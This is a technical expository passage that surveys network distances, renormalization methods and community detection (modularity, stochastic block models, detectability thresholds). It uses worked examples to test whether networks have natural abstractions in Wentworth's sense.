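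For θ = 0.6, then, two networks whose neighbourhoods look the same differ completely in the information they carry over long distances. On the graph, influence returns through the loops, and most spins come to point the same way. Montanari and colleagues proved that the spins around a typical node behave like an equal mixture of two states, one mostly up and one mostly down. Solving the equations for these states at θ = 0.6 gives an average spin of 0.89 in one and −0.89 in the other. Two spins at a typical distance of 18 hops therefore have a correlation of about 0.80, slightly less than the 0.87 between neighbours. If only a single path connected them, their correlation would be 0.0001.

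Gerschenfeld and Montanari explain the flaw in the appeal to trees. If one cuts out the region around a node, the nodes on the region's boundary are far apart in the remaining graph. Treating them as independent for that reason assumes that distant variables share almost no information, which is what has to be shown. Any distance built from a node's immediate surroundings has the same problem, since one cannot tell from the surroundings how the rest of the graph is connected.

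The bit that survives on the graph is whether most spins are up or down. Like the temperature of the row, it describes the whole system, and any large set of nodes reveals it. On the tree with θ = 0.8, the surviving information is instead about one particular root.

Loops do not always help information survive over long distances. In a *spin glass*, each edge favours either agreement or disagreement at random, so the spins do not form a common majority. Gerschenfeld and Montanari show that the tree and graph thresholds then coincide. For random graphs with an average of c neighbours per node, information survives if cθ² is above 1 and vanishes if it is below. The survey *Gibbs Measures and Phase Transitions on Sparse Random Graphs* (2009) reports that the two thresholds also coincide for colourings, and *Broadcasting with Random Matrices* (2023) extends the threshold to spin glasses whose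 edges also vary in strength.

### Distances from random walks

Hop distance depends only on the shortest path, but in the rumour example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, the number of paths and the number of friends who could receive each message mattered more. A rumour passed to one random friend at a time follows a *random walk*, and several distance measures are based on random walks.

The *hitting time* from u to v is the average number of steps a random walk from u takes to reach v. *A Tractable Approach to Finding Closest Truncated-commute-time Neighbors in Large Graphs* (2012) explains that it obeys the triangle inequality but is not symmetric. Adding the hitting times in both directions gives the *commute time*, which is a metric. If every edge is a wire with a resistance of one ohm, the commute time is the resistance between u and v multiplied by twice the number of edges in the network.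 Extra paths lower the resistance, as parallel wires do, so the commute time depends on all the paths between u and v. Adding one edge usually changes the commute time very little, though it can change the hop distance a lot.

People therefore expected commute times to be short within a cluster of nodes and long between clusters. Von Luxburg, Radl and Hein (2010), in *Hitting and commute times in large graphs are often misleading*, proved that in many large graphs they are neither. Divided by twice the number of edges, the commute time approaches

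1/dᵤ + 1/dᵥ,

where dᵤ and dᵥ are the numbers of neighbours of the two nodes. Nothing else about the graph matters in the limit. Every node then has the same nearest neighbour, namely whichever node has the most edges.

Suppose 1,000 people form two groups of 500, and each person has 90 friends in their own group and 10 in the other. A random walk between two people in the same group takes about 2,000 steps on average to go there and back, because it has to reach one particular person among 1,000. If the two people are in different groups, the walk also has to cross between groups in each direction. It changes groups at one step in ten, so this adds only about 20 steps, or 1%. With a million people and the same numbers of friends, it would add 0.001%. The length of the round trip changes far more if one of the two people has 110 friends instead of 100.

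In electrical terms, nearly all the resistance lies in the few wires next to the two end nodes, because current can take so many routes in between. Von Luxburg and colleagues also explain the result in terms of a random walk. By the time the walk gets near its target, its position no longer depends on where it started. The time this takes is called the *mixing time*, and commute times are much longer. Commute time is attractive because small changes to a graph barely affect it, but that stability arises because it hardly depends on the graph's structure.

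The proof assumes that even the least connected nodes gain neighbours as the graph grows, and that no severe bottleneck divides the graph. It therefore doesn't cover networks where many people have only one or two links, however large the network becomes. Where the proof applies, the effect often appears with only about 1,000 nodes.

*Diffusion distance* avoids the problem by stopping the walk early. The idea comes from work on diffusion maps by Ronald Coifman, Stéphane Lafon and colleagues in 2005, which *Network Geometry* (2020) cites in its treatment of distances based on spreading processes. Start one walk at i and another at j, let both run for t steps, and compare the probabilities of where they are:

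Dₜ(i,j)² = Σₖ [pₜ(k | i) − pₜ(k | j)]² / π(k).

Here pₜ(k | i) is the probability that a walk from i is at node k after t steps, and π(k) is the share of time a very long walk spends at k.

Diffusion distance is close to Wentworth's definition of abstraction. Let X be the starting node of a random walk and Y its position after t steps. The distance between nodes i and j is zero exactly when P(Y | X = i) = P(Y | X = j), which is when a summary of X can merge the two nodes without making predictions of Y worse. Diffusion distance compares the whole distribution of Y, so it doesn't depend on a single path or on the link to a single distant node.

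The number of steps, t, determines what the distance detects. In the example with two groups and otherwise random friendships, the distance after one step is about 4.1 for two people in the same group and 4.4 for people in different groups, since most pairs have few friends in common either way. After five steps it is below 0.02 within a group and about 0.66 between groups, so it reflects almost only which group each person belongs to. After 50 steps both distances are below 0.0001. The useful range of t begins when the distance no longer separates people within a group and ends when it no longer separates the groups, much like the plateaus that Chan, Lang and Jenner suggest looking for. But the formula doesn't specify t, and a network with groups inside groups may have several useful values.

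### Effective distance and the spread of epidemics

Distances like these are more convincing if they predict something that researchers did not use to build them. Brockmann and Helbing (2013), in *The Hidden Geometry of Complex, Network-Driven Contagion Phenomena*, tested one against the arrival times of epidemics. Let Pₘₙ be the fraction of travellers leaving place n who go directly to place m. The *effective distance* from n to m along that connection is

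dₘₙ = 1 − log Pₘₙ.

The distance between places without a direct connection is the smallest total length among all possible routes. The logarithm is used because probabilities multiply along a route, while lengths should add. The 1 ensures that each additional leg lengthens the route, even if every traveller takes it.

We can apply this to the rumour, using natural logarithms. Ana passes it to the celebrity with probability 1/10, a length of 3.3, and the celebrity passes it to Ben with probability 1/1,000, a length of 7.9, so Ben is at distance 11.2 from Ana. Chloe is three steps away, each with probability 1/10, so she is at distance 9.9. Effective distance therefore puts Chloe nearer than Ben, although she is more hops away. The distance from Ana to the celebrity is 3.3 but the distance back is 7.9, so effective distance is not symmetric and therefore not a metric.

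Brockmann and Helbing used passenger traffic data from 4,069 airports to simulate an epidemic that began in Hong Kong. Map distance explained 34% of the variation in when the disease reached each airport, while effective distance explained 97%. The outbreak looked scattered on a map, but it spread outward as a regular wave when they plotted places by effective distance from Hong Kong. For the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, map distance from Mexico explained only 4% of the variation in arrival dates across 140 countries. Effective distance had a clear linear relation to those dates and to the arrival dates of SARS in 29 countries in 2003, though with more scatter than in the simulation.

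The wave moves at a nearly constant speed, so

arrival time = effective distance / effective speed.

The distances depend only on the traffic, while the infectiousness of the disease and the rate of recovery affect only the speed of spread. If one city is twice as far as another from the outbreak, any disease should take twice as long to reach it. This distance is close to being a property of the network itself, because the same distances apply to many different processes.

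Effective distance counts only one best route, but Ana's rumour can reach Chloe by 81 equally likely three-step routes. Apart from the amount it adds for the extra step, effective distance therefore makes Chloe seem about ten times as likely as Ben to hear the rumour, when the true ratio is about 800. *Effective Distances for Epidemics Spreading on Complex Networks* (2016) generalizes the measure to random walks, which include all the routes. The two versions predict arrival times equally well on locally tree-like networks with equal edge weights, because the shortest path dominates there.

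The agreement between processes also has limits. In a *threshold contagion*, people adopt something, such as a demanding new habit, only once a certain share of their friends have. *Topological data analysis of contagion maps for examining spreading processes on networks* (2014) found that the geometry of such contagions depends sensitively on the threshold, and contrasted this with Brockmann and Helbing's result. Suppose people in a ring-shaped small-world network have ten friends each and adopt a habit only when at least two of them have. A single friendship across the ring can carry influenza to the other side but can't by itself carry the habit, so it brings the two sides close together only for influenza. A network can therefore have one natural distance for a family of similar processes without having one for everything that spreads on it.

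Effective distance can also be used to find where an outbreak began. The infected places should form a regular wave only when distance is measured from the true origin, so Brockmann and Helbing tried every possible origin and looked for the most regular pattern. *Networked Infectiousness* (2025) uses the same method on a simulated epidemic and recovers Beirut as the origin, with the disease spreading from it in circular fronts. For H1N1, Brockmann and Helbing's method correctly identified Mexico in weeks 24, 26 and 27 of 2009, when the virus had already spread widely, but picked the United States in week 29. They also applied it to a 2011 outbreak of food poisoning in Germany, using an estimated network of food shipments between 412 districts instead of air traffic. It identified the right district, Uelzen, in three of the four weeks they tested, though other districts scored nearly as well.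 As with the leaves of the tree, the pattern across many places gave much more information about the origin than the case count in any one of them.

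## Renormalizing a network

Diffusion distance depends on a chosen walk length, and effective distance depends on where an outbreak starts. Physicists who study networks have mostly used a different approach to scale, called *renormalization*. They merge nodes that are close by some rule to get a smaller network, then repeat. The merged nodes are candidates for the network's high-level objects.

Leo Kadanoff introduced the idea for magnets in 1966. We divide a square grid of spins into three-by-three blocks, replace each block with a single spin that points the way most of the block points, and shrink the picture to restore the original spacing. Repeating this makes the picture more random above a critical temperature and more uniform below it. At the critical temperature, the picture keeps the same statistics at every scale. In the row of spins, we can keep every second spin. The result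 is another row of the same kind, but the correlation between neighbours falls from 0.8 to 0.64. Repeating the step lowers it to 0.41 and then to 0.17.

The blocks on a grid all have the same size, shape and number of neighbours. A network in which one person has 1,000 friends and another has two can't be divided into blocks like that. *Network Renormalization* (Gabrielli, Garlaschelli and colleagues, 2024) reviews the many substitutes that researchers have tried. Most of them become the same procedure on a regular lattice, but they can give conflicting results on real networks. The four methods below differ in which nodes they merge, but most then link two merged nodes if any member of one has a link to any member of the other.

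### Box covering by hop distance

*Self-similarity of complex networks* (Song, Havlin and Makse, 2005) gives a method that needs only the network and a box size ℓ. A box is a set of nodes that are all fewer than ℓ hops from each other. The method covers the network with as few boxes as possible, then replaces each box with a single node.

If the network looks alike at every scale, the number of boxes should follow a power law,

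N(ℓ) ∝ ℓ^(−d),

where d acts as a dimension. On a square grid, boxes twice as wide cover the same area with a quarter of the number, so d is 2. For 325,729 pages of the World Wide Web, Song and colleagues found d = 4.1, which means that doubling the box size cuts the number of boxes about 17-fold. They found 6.3 for a network of 392,340 film actors, 2.3 for the protein networks of humans and the bacterium *E. coli*, and an average of 3.5 for the biochemical networks of 43 species.

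These networks are also *scale-free*, meaning that the share of nodes with k links falls off as k^(−γ). Merging left γ unchanged. A merged node has a fraction of the links of its best-connected member, and this fraction shrinks with box size ℓ as ℓ^(−d′). These results imply that γ = 1 + d/d′. For the web, d′ is 2.5, so γ is 2.64, close to the 2.6 found by counting links directly.

A power law is surprising in a small-world network because the number of nodes within ℓ hops of a typical starting point grows exponentially with ℓ, by a factor of about 3.6 per hop on the web. Song and colleagues explain that a few hubs lie close to almost every page, so an average over starting pages counts them repeatedly, whereas a covering puts each hub in only one box. With the same hop distance, the web's dimension is therefore 4.1 when measured by covering and infinite when measured by averaging over starting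 pages.

The number of boxes needed to cover a network doesn't always follow a power law. On a map of the Internet's computers and routers it fell faster than a power law, and on the protein networks of the fruit fly and the bacterium *H. pylori* it fell exponentially. Song and colleagues suspected that incomplete data was the cause. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also found no power law in the Barabási–Albert model, which grows an artificial network by attaching new nodes preferentially to well-connected ones and so has no missing data.

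Even the successes are hard to test. Finding the smallest number of boxes is computationally intractable for large networks, so researchers approximate it, and short paths leave few box sizes to compare. For real networks, *Towards a Better Understanding of the Characteristics of Fractal Networks* (2022) therefore skips the standard statistical tests for power laws and checks only whether a power law fits better than an exponential. *Self-similarity of mobility networks* (2026) fixes the number of nodes in each box instead of setting a hop limit, and fills each box with a heavily weighted node and its heaviest neighbours.

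### Positions on a hidden circle

García-Pérez, Boguñá and Serrano (2017), in *Multiscale unfolding of real networks by geometric renormalization*, argue that hop counts take too few different values to serve as a scale. They estimate a finer distance by placing every node on a circle, where nearby nodes are similar, and giving it a hidden popularity κ. Two nodes that are d apart along the circle have a link with probability

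p = 1 / [1 + (d / (μκᵢκⱼ))^β].

Here μ sets the total number of links and β sets how sharply the probability of a link falls with distance. A statistical fit finds the positions that make the observed network most likely. The same model can also place the nodes in a hyperbolic plane, with popular nodes near the centre. Area in that plane grows exponentially with distance from the centre, so it has room for layers that grow too fast to fit in ordinary space.

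Renormalization merges each pair of consecutive nodes on the circle, whether or not they are linked. The merged node's popularity is (κ₁^β + κ₂^β)^(1/β), so when β = 2, popularities of 3 and 4 give 5. With this choice, the formula for p keeps approximately the same form on a circle with half as many nodes.

This method was tested on six scale-free networks: 23,748 subnetworks of the Internet, 3,397 airports, 1,436 substances in human metabolism, 4,100 human proteins, 2,476 chords in a set of songs, and 7,377 words in Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After adjustment for the change in the average number of links per node, the distribution of links per node kept its shape as the networks shrank. So did the *clustering*, which is how often two neighbours of a node are neighbours of each other. Communities found in a much smaller version of a network still marked out good communities in the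 original. According to Gabrielli and colleagues, box covering preserves the distribution of links but not clustering.

The average number of links per node does change. For the Internet, the theory predicts that it grows about 1.6-fold each time the number of nodes halves. García-Pérez and colleagues removed the excess links to make small replicas of each network, then simulated an Ising magnet, an epidemic and synchronizing oscillators on them. All three behaved almost as they did on the full networks.

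The method depends on the network fitting the circle well, and not every network does. Even when a network follows the model exactly, merging can change its structure. If γ is above 3 and β is above 2, merging gradually turns the network into a plain ring, and its short paths disappear. If β is below (γ − 1)/2, the network stops being scale-free.

### Diffusion time

Villegas, Gili and colleagues (2022), in *Laplacian Renormalization Group for heterogeneous networks*, object that a hidden space is an assumption made in advance. They use only the way heat would spread through the network. Put one unit of heat on node j and let it flow along each edge at a rate equal to the temperature difference between the ends. After time τ, the amount at node i is the entry Kᵢⱼ of the matrix

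K = e^(−τL).

L is the *Laplacian matrix*, which has each node's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for each linked pair. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are the rates at which different patterns of heat fade. A temperature difference between two neighbours usually fades fast, while one between two weakly connected halves of the network fades slowly.

Dividing K by the sum of its diagonal entries gives the *density matrix*, a term from quantum physics. Its eigenvalues are the relative strengths of the patterns that remain at time τ:

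μₖ = e^(−λₖτ) / Σⱼ e^(−λⱼτ).

Their entropy is S = −Σ μₖ log μₖ. One can read e^S as the effective number of patterns still present, which falls from the number of nodes at time zero to 1 when the heat has spread evenly. The *heat capacity*,

C = −dS / d(log τ),

is the rate of that fall on a logarithmic time scale, and a peak in C marks a time at which some layer of structure dissolves. For a network of four dense modules with sparse links between them, Villegas and colleagues found two peaks, one when heat has spread within the modules and one when it has spread between them. The peaks also suggest how many steps to use for diffusion distance.

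The simpler of two merging rules joins nodes i and j when Kᵢⱼ is at least as large as the smaller of Kᵢᵢ and Kⱼⱼ, which means that one of the two nodes has no more of its own heat left than it has received from the other. Each set of connected nodes becomes one merged node. The more rigorous rule discards patterns that fade at a rate of 1/τ or faster. If m patterns remain, it joins pairs of nodes in order of Kᵢⱼ, largest first, until there are m clusters. It then rescales time so that τ becomes the new unit.

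Repeated merging left the distribution of links and the average number of links unchanged in random trees and in Barabási–Albert networks. In contrast, the heat capacity of a random graph with 30 links per node has a single peak, and merging near that peak collapses the whole graph into one node. Villegas and colleagues also shrank the metabolic networks of several species while keeping the distribution of links consistent, though only those of the mouse and *E. coli* had the clean spectrum of a scale-invariant network. In such a network, the heat capacity stays constant over a wide range of times at half the network's dimension as measured by diffusion, which gives 1 for a square grid and 2/3 for a random tree. *Networks with many structural scales* (2024) applies this stricter standard to natural and artificial networks, and finds notable features of scale invariance in the wiring of the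 human brain.

Taken literally, the simpler rule merges no nodes on a ring, although Gabrielli and colleagues write that the procedure reproduces Kadanoff's blocks on regular lattices. All nodes of a ring are equivalent, so each keeps more of its own heat than any other node receives from it, however long the heat spreads. The more rigorous rule produces ties on a ring, so someone has to choose where the blocks begin. Kadanoff's method requires the same arbitrary choice, which does no harm on a lattice because every choice gives equivalent blocks.

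*Bipartite* networks need a different kind of diffusion. They have two classes of nodes, such as women and the social events they attended, and links only join nodes of one class to nodes of the other. *Two-mode geometry controls multiscale organization in bipartite systems* (2026) points out that the standard method merges nodes across the two classes, and proposes a version that merges women only with women and events only with events.

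*Higher-order* networks also include interactions among three or more nodes, such as papers with three authors. *Higher-order Laplacian Renormalization* (2024) lets heat pass between units of one size through units of another, for example from edge to edge through the triangles they share. In artificial networks that grow by adding triangles along edges, this combination of edges and triangles gave the strongest scale invariance. According to Gabrielli and colleagues, most real datasets are scale-invariant only for particular sizes of unit. A network can thus have a natural scale for its pairs but none for its triples. Merging nodes may not preserve the distinction between pairs and groups, since *Collective dynamics on higher-order networks* (2025) reports that reducing a network of pairs can create interactions among larger groups.

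### Any grouping at all

Garuccio, Lalli and Garlaschelli (2020), in *Multiscale network renormalization*, leave the grouping to the analyst. They ask which random network model keeps its form under every possible grouping, however uneven. Assuming that links are independent of each other, the only answer is

pᵢⱼ = 1 − exp[−δ xᵢ xⱼ f(dᵢⱼ)].

Each node has a positive weight x, called its fitness, and δ sets the overall density of links. The factor f can depend on a distance between the nodes, but setting it to 1 removes distance from the model.

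With f = 1 the reason is short. Two merged nodes I and J have no link only if every pair of their members has none, and the probability of that is

Π exp(−δ xᵢ xⱼ) = exp[−δ (Σxᵢ)(Σxⱼ)].

So the merged nodes follow the original formula, with weights equal to the sums of their members' weights. A random graph in which every link has probability 0.1 lacks this property. If some of its nodes are merged into pairs, two pairs are linked with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34, but a pair and a single node are linked with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so a single probability no longer describes the graph. Garuccio and colleagues show that models with fixed communities and models with preferential attachment are not renormalizable in this sense either.

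They tested the model on international trade in 2011, using GDP as the weight of each of 183 countries and one divided by geographical distance as f. They grouped neighbouring countries step by step until ten blocks were left, and fitted δ only once, to the number of links between individual countries. The model then matched the density of links, the clustering and the number of links that trading partners had over a wide range of the 18 levels. The trade network is not scale-free, so a network can look similar at different scales even if its numbers of links per node don't follow a power law.

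*Renormalisation of Inhomogeneous Random Graphs* (2026) distinguishes this approach, which follows a whole family of random graphs, from rules that shrink one given graph. Because the approach is so general, it cannot be used to identify which nodes belong together.

### One network merged in different ways

The methods also disagree about what a move to a larger scale consists of.

| Method | One scale up means |
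|---|---|
| Box covering | Boxes that span more hops |
| Geometric | Twice as many original nodes in each block of the circle |
| Laplacian | A longer diffusion time |
| Multiscale | Any coarser grouping |

A small example shows how much the results can differ. Twelve people work in two teams, A1 to A6 and B1 to B6. Within each team, all pairs are friends except 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6. Each person is also friends with the person with the same number on the other team. Everyone therefore has four friends on their own team and one on the other.

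In box covering with ℓ = 3, people in the same box are at most two hops apart. A1 and B2 are three hops apart, so at least two boxes are needed. One solution with two boxes puts each team in its own box. Another puts the odd numbers from both teams in one box and the even numbers in the other. For example, A1 reaches B3 in two hops through A3. Both solutions use the minimum number of boxes, so the method does not favor the teams.

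Diffusion does group the nodes by team. The contrast between a warm team and a cold one fades at rate 2, and every other uneven pattern fades at rate 4 or faster. Setting τ = 1/3 puts the cut-off at rate 3, so two patterns remain (the even spread and the contrast between teams), and the network is reduced to two merged nodes. At that time, 10.9% of A1's heat is with each friend on the same team and 8.4% is with B1. The procedure joins the pairs with the largest shares first, so it connects each team completely before joining anyone across teams, and it stops once both teams are connected.

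The multiscale model with equal weights and f = 1 allows either grouping. Either way, each merged node has weight 6, and the probability of a link between the two is 1 − exp(−36δ). Both groupings also produce the same reduced network, two linked nodes, although each node is a whole team in one case and half of each team in the other. The grouping therefore cannot be determined from the reduced network alone.

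*Harmonic morphisms and dynamical invariants in network renormalization* (2026) compares geometric renormalization, Laplacian renormalization and a method that trains a neural network to merge nodes, all on real networks. The paper measures how well random walks on the reduced network correspond to those on the original. As the networks shrink, this correspondence changes in a way characteristic of each method, both on a network of European roads and on average over 16 networks.

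### Whether self-similarity identifies the right distance

García-Pérez and colleagues regard self-similarity as evidence that real networks have hidden metric spaces. It is some evidence, because a test for self-similarity can come out negative, as it does when box covering is applied to the router map. But the result depends on the method as well as the network. Barabási–Albert networks are not self-similar under box covering, yet they keep their distribution of links when nodes are merged based on diffusion.

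Self-similarity also appears in networks where distance plays little or no part. *Self-similarity in Fractal and Non-fractal Networks* finds that box covering can preserve the distribution of links even when the box counts don't follow a power law. Clustering is the usual sign of an underlying geometry. The circle model with β below 1 loses it in the limit of large networks, but Gabrielli and colleagues report that the model can still be renormalized. In the multiscale model, networks stay in the same family when nodes are grouped without regard to distance. If the weights x are random with an infinite mean, that model even produces clustering without any geometry, so neither self-similarity nor clustering is enough to show that a network has an underlying geometry.

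For natural abstractions, self-similarity may be the wrong thing to look for. A network that looks the same at every scale has a constant heat capacity, so no scale stands out as the place to stop merging. The network of four modules is not self-similar, and the two peaks in its heat capacity mark a range of times in which "four groups" is a good description. Critics of Wentworth's theory asked for separate levels of this kind.

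A more demanding test is whether the merged nodes predict something that wasn't used to choose them. The trade model passes one version, because a parameter fitted to single countries also works for blocks of countries, and the small replicas pass another. But both results concern statistics of whole networks, which very different groupings can share. Behaviour on a network can also depend on detail that merging removes. Gabrielli and colleagues write that models of aggregated networks missed how shocks spread between firms in the 2008 financial crisis and how Covid-19 spread between individuals. They list renormalizing a process together with its network as an open problem.

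Wentworth's own criterion, how well a summary predicts variables further away, does distinguish grouping the twelve people by team from grouping them by odd and even numbers. Suppose a message starts with a random person and moves at random between friends, at an average rate of one move per unit of time along each friendship. After half a unit of time, the message has a 0.68 probability of being in the team where it started, but only a 0.57 probability of being in the odd or even group where it started. Knowing the starting team gives 0.10 bits of information about the current team, while knowing the starting odd or even group gives 0.013 bits about the current group.

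## Why one network has many community structures

In *community detection*, researchers look directly for a good division of a network's nodes into groups. *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* (Peel, Larremore and Clauset, 2016) describes this task as coarse-graining, because replacing each group with a single node gives a smaller network. A community is usually a set of nodes with more links to each other than to the rest of the network, but there is no agreed definition. *Community detection in networks* (Fortunato and Hric, 2016) calls finding communities an "ill-defined problem", and according to *Geometry and Geography of Complex Networks* (2025), the merits of each method still depend on what one means by a community.

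### Modularity and the resolution limit

The most popular score for a division is *modularity*. It compares the links inside each group with the number expected if links joined nodes at random while every node kept its number of links:

Q = Σ [lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)²].

The sum runs over the groups. L is the number of links in the network, lₛ is the number inside group s, and dₛ is the sum of its members' link counts. The twelve people in two teams have 30 friendships in total. Each team has 12 friendships inside it and dₛ = 30, so dividing the people by team gives Q = 2 × (12/30 − 1/4) = 0.30. The odd and even groups have nine friendships inside each, which gives only 0.10, so modularity favours the teams, unlike box covering.

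It does less well on an example from Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*. Take 30 *cliques* of five people, in which everyone knows everyone else, and arrange them in a ring with a single friendship between each clique and the next. There are 10 friendships in each clique and 30 between cliques, so L is 330. Treating each clique as a group gives

Q = 30 × [10/330 − (22/660)²] = 0.876,

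while merging neighbouring cliques in pairs gives

Q = 15 × [21/330 − (44/660)²] = 0.888.

The merged division scores higher because two neighbouring cliques have one friendship between them, and random linking would give them only 22 × 22/660 = 0.73 on average. In a ring of 20 cliques the expected number is 1.1, so keeping the cliques separate scores higher. Pairs score higher than single cliques once there are more than 22 cliques, and groups of three score higher than pairs above 66. Adding people on the far side of the ring can therefore change which groups have the highest modularity here, even though nothing nearby has changed.

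Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, trace the problem to the assumption that any node could link to any other, however large the network. The problem disappeared when they spread each clique's outside links thinly over all the other cliques, without changing the total weight of links inside or outside each clique.

Other scores do better on the ring. *Z-score-based modularity for community detection in networks* (2015) proves that a rescaled modularity never merges neighbouring cliques. But it is hard to say in general what a method should do. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) points out that one definition of "resolution-limit-free" is met by a method that returns each connected piece of the network as a group, which would put the entire ring in one group. A method can also keep several levels of grouping.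 On a ring of 24 cliques, the hierarchical method in *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014) merged cliques at its first level and separated them correctly at its second.

### Many divisions with nearly the same score

There are two ways to pair off the 30 cliques with their neighbours. The two pairings have exactly equal scores but no pairs in common. If each clique can either stay alone or join one neighbour, there are 1,860,498 possible divisions, all with scores between 0.876 and 0.888.

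Good and colleagues show that this is typical of networks with many groups. Merging two of k groups of similar size lowers modularity by at most 2/k², which is 0.005 for 20 groups. Even if the groups are connected only in a chain, merging or separating each of the k − 1 neighbouring pairs gives 2^(k−1) divisions, or 524,288 for 20 groups. Some of these are poor, such as the one that merges every group, but the number of good ones still grows exponentially with k. High-scoring divisions are therefore easy to find, and different algorithms often find different ones.

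These differences can be large in real networks. Good and colleagues sampled high-scoring divisions of the 482-node metabolic network of *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis. Almost half of the variation between divisions came from the membership of their two largest groups. The average density of links within groups was more consistent than the distribution of group sizes, so a researcher might trust a statement about density but not any particular list of members.

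### Block models and the karate club

Modularity scores a division without a hypothesis about how the network arose. A *stochastic block model* supplies one. Each node i belongs to a group gᵢ, and the probability of a link between two nodes depends only on their groups:

P(link between i and j) = ω(gᵢ, gⱼ).

Members of a group need not be linked to each other, so the two classes of a bipartite network can each be a group. Fitting the model means searching for the groups and probabilities that make the observed network most likely.

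The links are independent given the groups and the values of ω. Group membership therefore meets the mediation condition for a natural latent by construction, with the links as the parts. The redundancy condition is harder to meet, because separate parts of the network must each reveal the groups.

Zachary's karate club, a standard test case, records social ties among 34 members of a club that split into two factions after a dispute. Researchers often judge an algorithm by whether it finds the factions. Peel and colleagues found that the basic block model has two separate peaks in likelihood on this network. One matches the factions, but the higher one divides the club into leaders and followers. In the *degree-corrected* version, which allows members of the same group to have very different numbers of links, the best division is closer to the factions. The corrected model therefore looks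 better when judged against the factions, but the basic model might have looked better on the same network if Zachary had recorded who the club's officers were instead.

Peel and colleagues also prove that a network alone never determines its true groups. Any network could have come from a model with a single group, in which all links are equally likely. It could also have come from a model that puts every node in its own group and specifies each link exactly. Their proof is not very troubling in practice, because the second model only lists the links without explaining them. The karate club is a more convincing example because both of its divisions make sense.

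Peel and colleagues proved a no-free-lunch theorem, which states that all community detection methods have the same average accuracy if every possible problem counts equally. (Jon Kleinberg's impossibility theorem for clustering is a different result, which shows that three intuitive requirements conflict.) The equal averages depend on how one measures the similarity of two divisions. For example, three nodes can be divided into groups in five ways. Under normalized mutual information, a common measure, a method that ignores the network and always puts each node in its own group averages 0.66 across these five divisions, while one that always returns a single group averages 0.20. Peel and colleagues use an adjusted measure that removes such advantages almost entirely.

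Counting every problem equally is a strong assumption because it includes all the cases in which the "true" groups have nothing to do with the links. One method can still be better than another on gene or friendship networks. The theorem therefore allows different learners to find the same groups if their assumptions suit the networks they are applied to.

### Groups that the network does not reveal

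Even when a block model is exactly right, the groups may be impossible to find. Suppose n people form two equal groups, and two people are friends with probability a/n if they are in the same group and b/n otherwise. When n is large, an algorithm that sees only the friendships can do better than guessing if

(a − b)² > 2(a + b),

and no algorithm can if the left side is smaller. *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* (2022) gives the corresponding threshold for q groups, with q(a + (q − 1)b) on the right. In both cases below, people have five friends on average:

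| a | b | Friends in own group | Friends in other group | (a − b)² | 2(a + b) | Detectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 36 | 20 | Yes |
| 7 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 16 | 20 | No |

This is the same as the tree threshold bθ² = 1, because a node's surroundings in the block model resemble a broadcasting tree, as *How Robust are Reconstruction Thresholds for Community Detection?* (2015) notes.

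Group membership can have a large effect on who befriends whom even when different observers would not discover the groups from the friendships. With 1,000 people, the undetectable groups have about 1,750 friendships within them and 750 between them, a difference that is obvious to anyone with the membership list. Someone without the list can find other equal divisions with even fewer friendships across them, so the true one does not stand out. Peel and colleagues developed a test that can detect a relation between known labels and a network even when the groups are below this threshold.

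Even above the threshold, the answer may be incomplete. When people have five friends on average, about 0.7% have none, so they have no links to indicate their group.

Sometimes computing power limits which groups an observer can find. *Information-theoretic thresholds for community detection in sparse networks* (2016) shows that with five or more groups, detection can be possible below the usual threshold if people avoid their own group strongly enough. But the algorithm in the proof takes exponential time, so a realistic observer might miss groups that the network determines.

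### Comparing models instead of choosing one division

One way to address these problems is to give every division a probability and compare models by how well they account for the network. In *Revealing Consensus and Dissensus between Network Partitions*, Peixoto (2021) samples many divisions according to their probability and groups similar ones into *modes*.

For the karate club, a common degree-corrected block model gave 30 modes. The most probable put everyone in one group, the second roughly separated leaders from followers, and the accepted factions ranked only ninth. That model allows several links between the same two people, which this network does not have. A version that corrects for this gave nine modes. The first split one of the factions further, and the second matched the accepted factions.

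Peixoto compares models by *description length*, the amount of information needed to encode the network with the model. Correcting for nodes' numbers of links (degree correction) shortens it from about 318 bits to 249, a decisive improvement. But the best versions, which also arrange groups in a hierarchy, need about 246 bits without the correction and 248 with it, which favours the uncorrected version by odds of less than three to one. Model comparison therefore easily rules out a bad model but hardly settles whether to use degree correction, the choice that separated leaders and followers from factions in Peel and colleagues' analysis.

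Agreement among the probable divisions is not a sign of a good model. For a network linking American college football teams that played each other, the common model concentrated on one division into ten groups, while the better-fitting model gave seven modes.

### Different divisions for different processes

A second reply is that several divisions can be right at once. *Different approaches to community detection* (Rosvall, Delvenne and colleagues, 2017) argues that people divide networks for different reasons and should choose a method that suits their purpose.

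Peel and colleagues' study of 71 lawyers at a law firm gives this some support. For three networks (friendship, advice and shared cases), they tested whether an attribute describes the network better than the same labels shuffled randomly among the lawyers. Office location and status (partner or associate) were clearly related to all three networks. The type of practice, corporate law or litigation, was strongly related to advice and shared cases but only weakly to friendship. Law school was not significantly related to any of them. A summary for predicting who will ask whom for advice should therefore probably include the type of practice, while one for predicting friendships could leave it out with less loss of accuracy.

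A list of nodes and links may therefore not be enough to define a natural abstraction. But the choice of groups is not arbitrary. Once someone specifies what spreads through the firm and what they want to predict, Wentworth's criterion can favour one division over another, as it did for the message passing between the two teams.

### What the divisions share

Rival divisions are often different combinations of the same smaller groups. The two best pairings of the ring merge entirely different pairs of cliques, but neither splits a clique. Two people in the same clique are therefore grouped together in both pairings, two people in neighbouring cliques are together in one of them, and any other two people are together in neither. Combining the pairings recovers both the cliques and their order around the ring, which neither pairing does alone.

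*Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) describes how researchers use such counts in *consensus clustering*. They tabulate how often each pair of nodes shares a group, cluster the table, and repeat until the result is stable. Reducing the table to a single division can discard useful information. For example, any single division of the ring that treats all neighbouring cliques alike must either separate them all or merge the entire ring.

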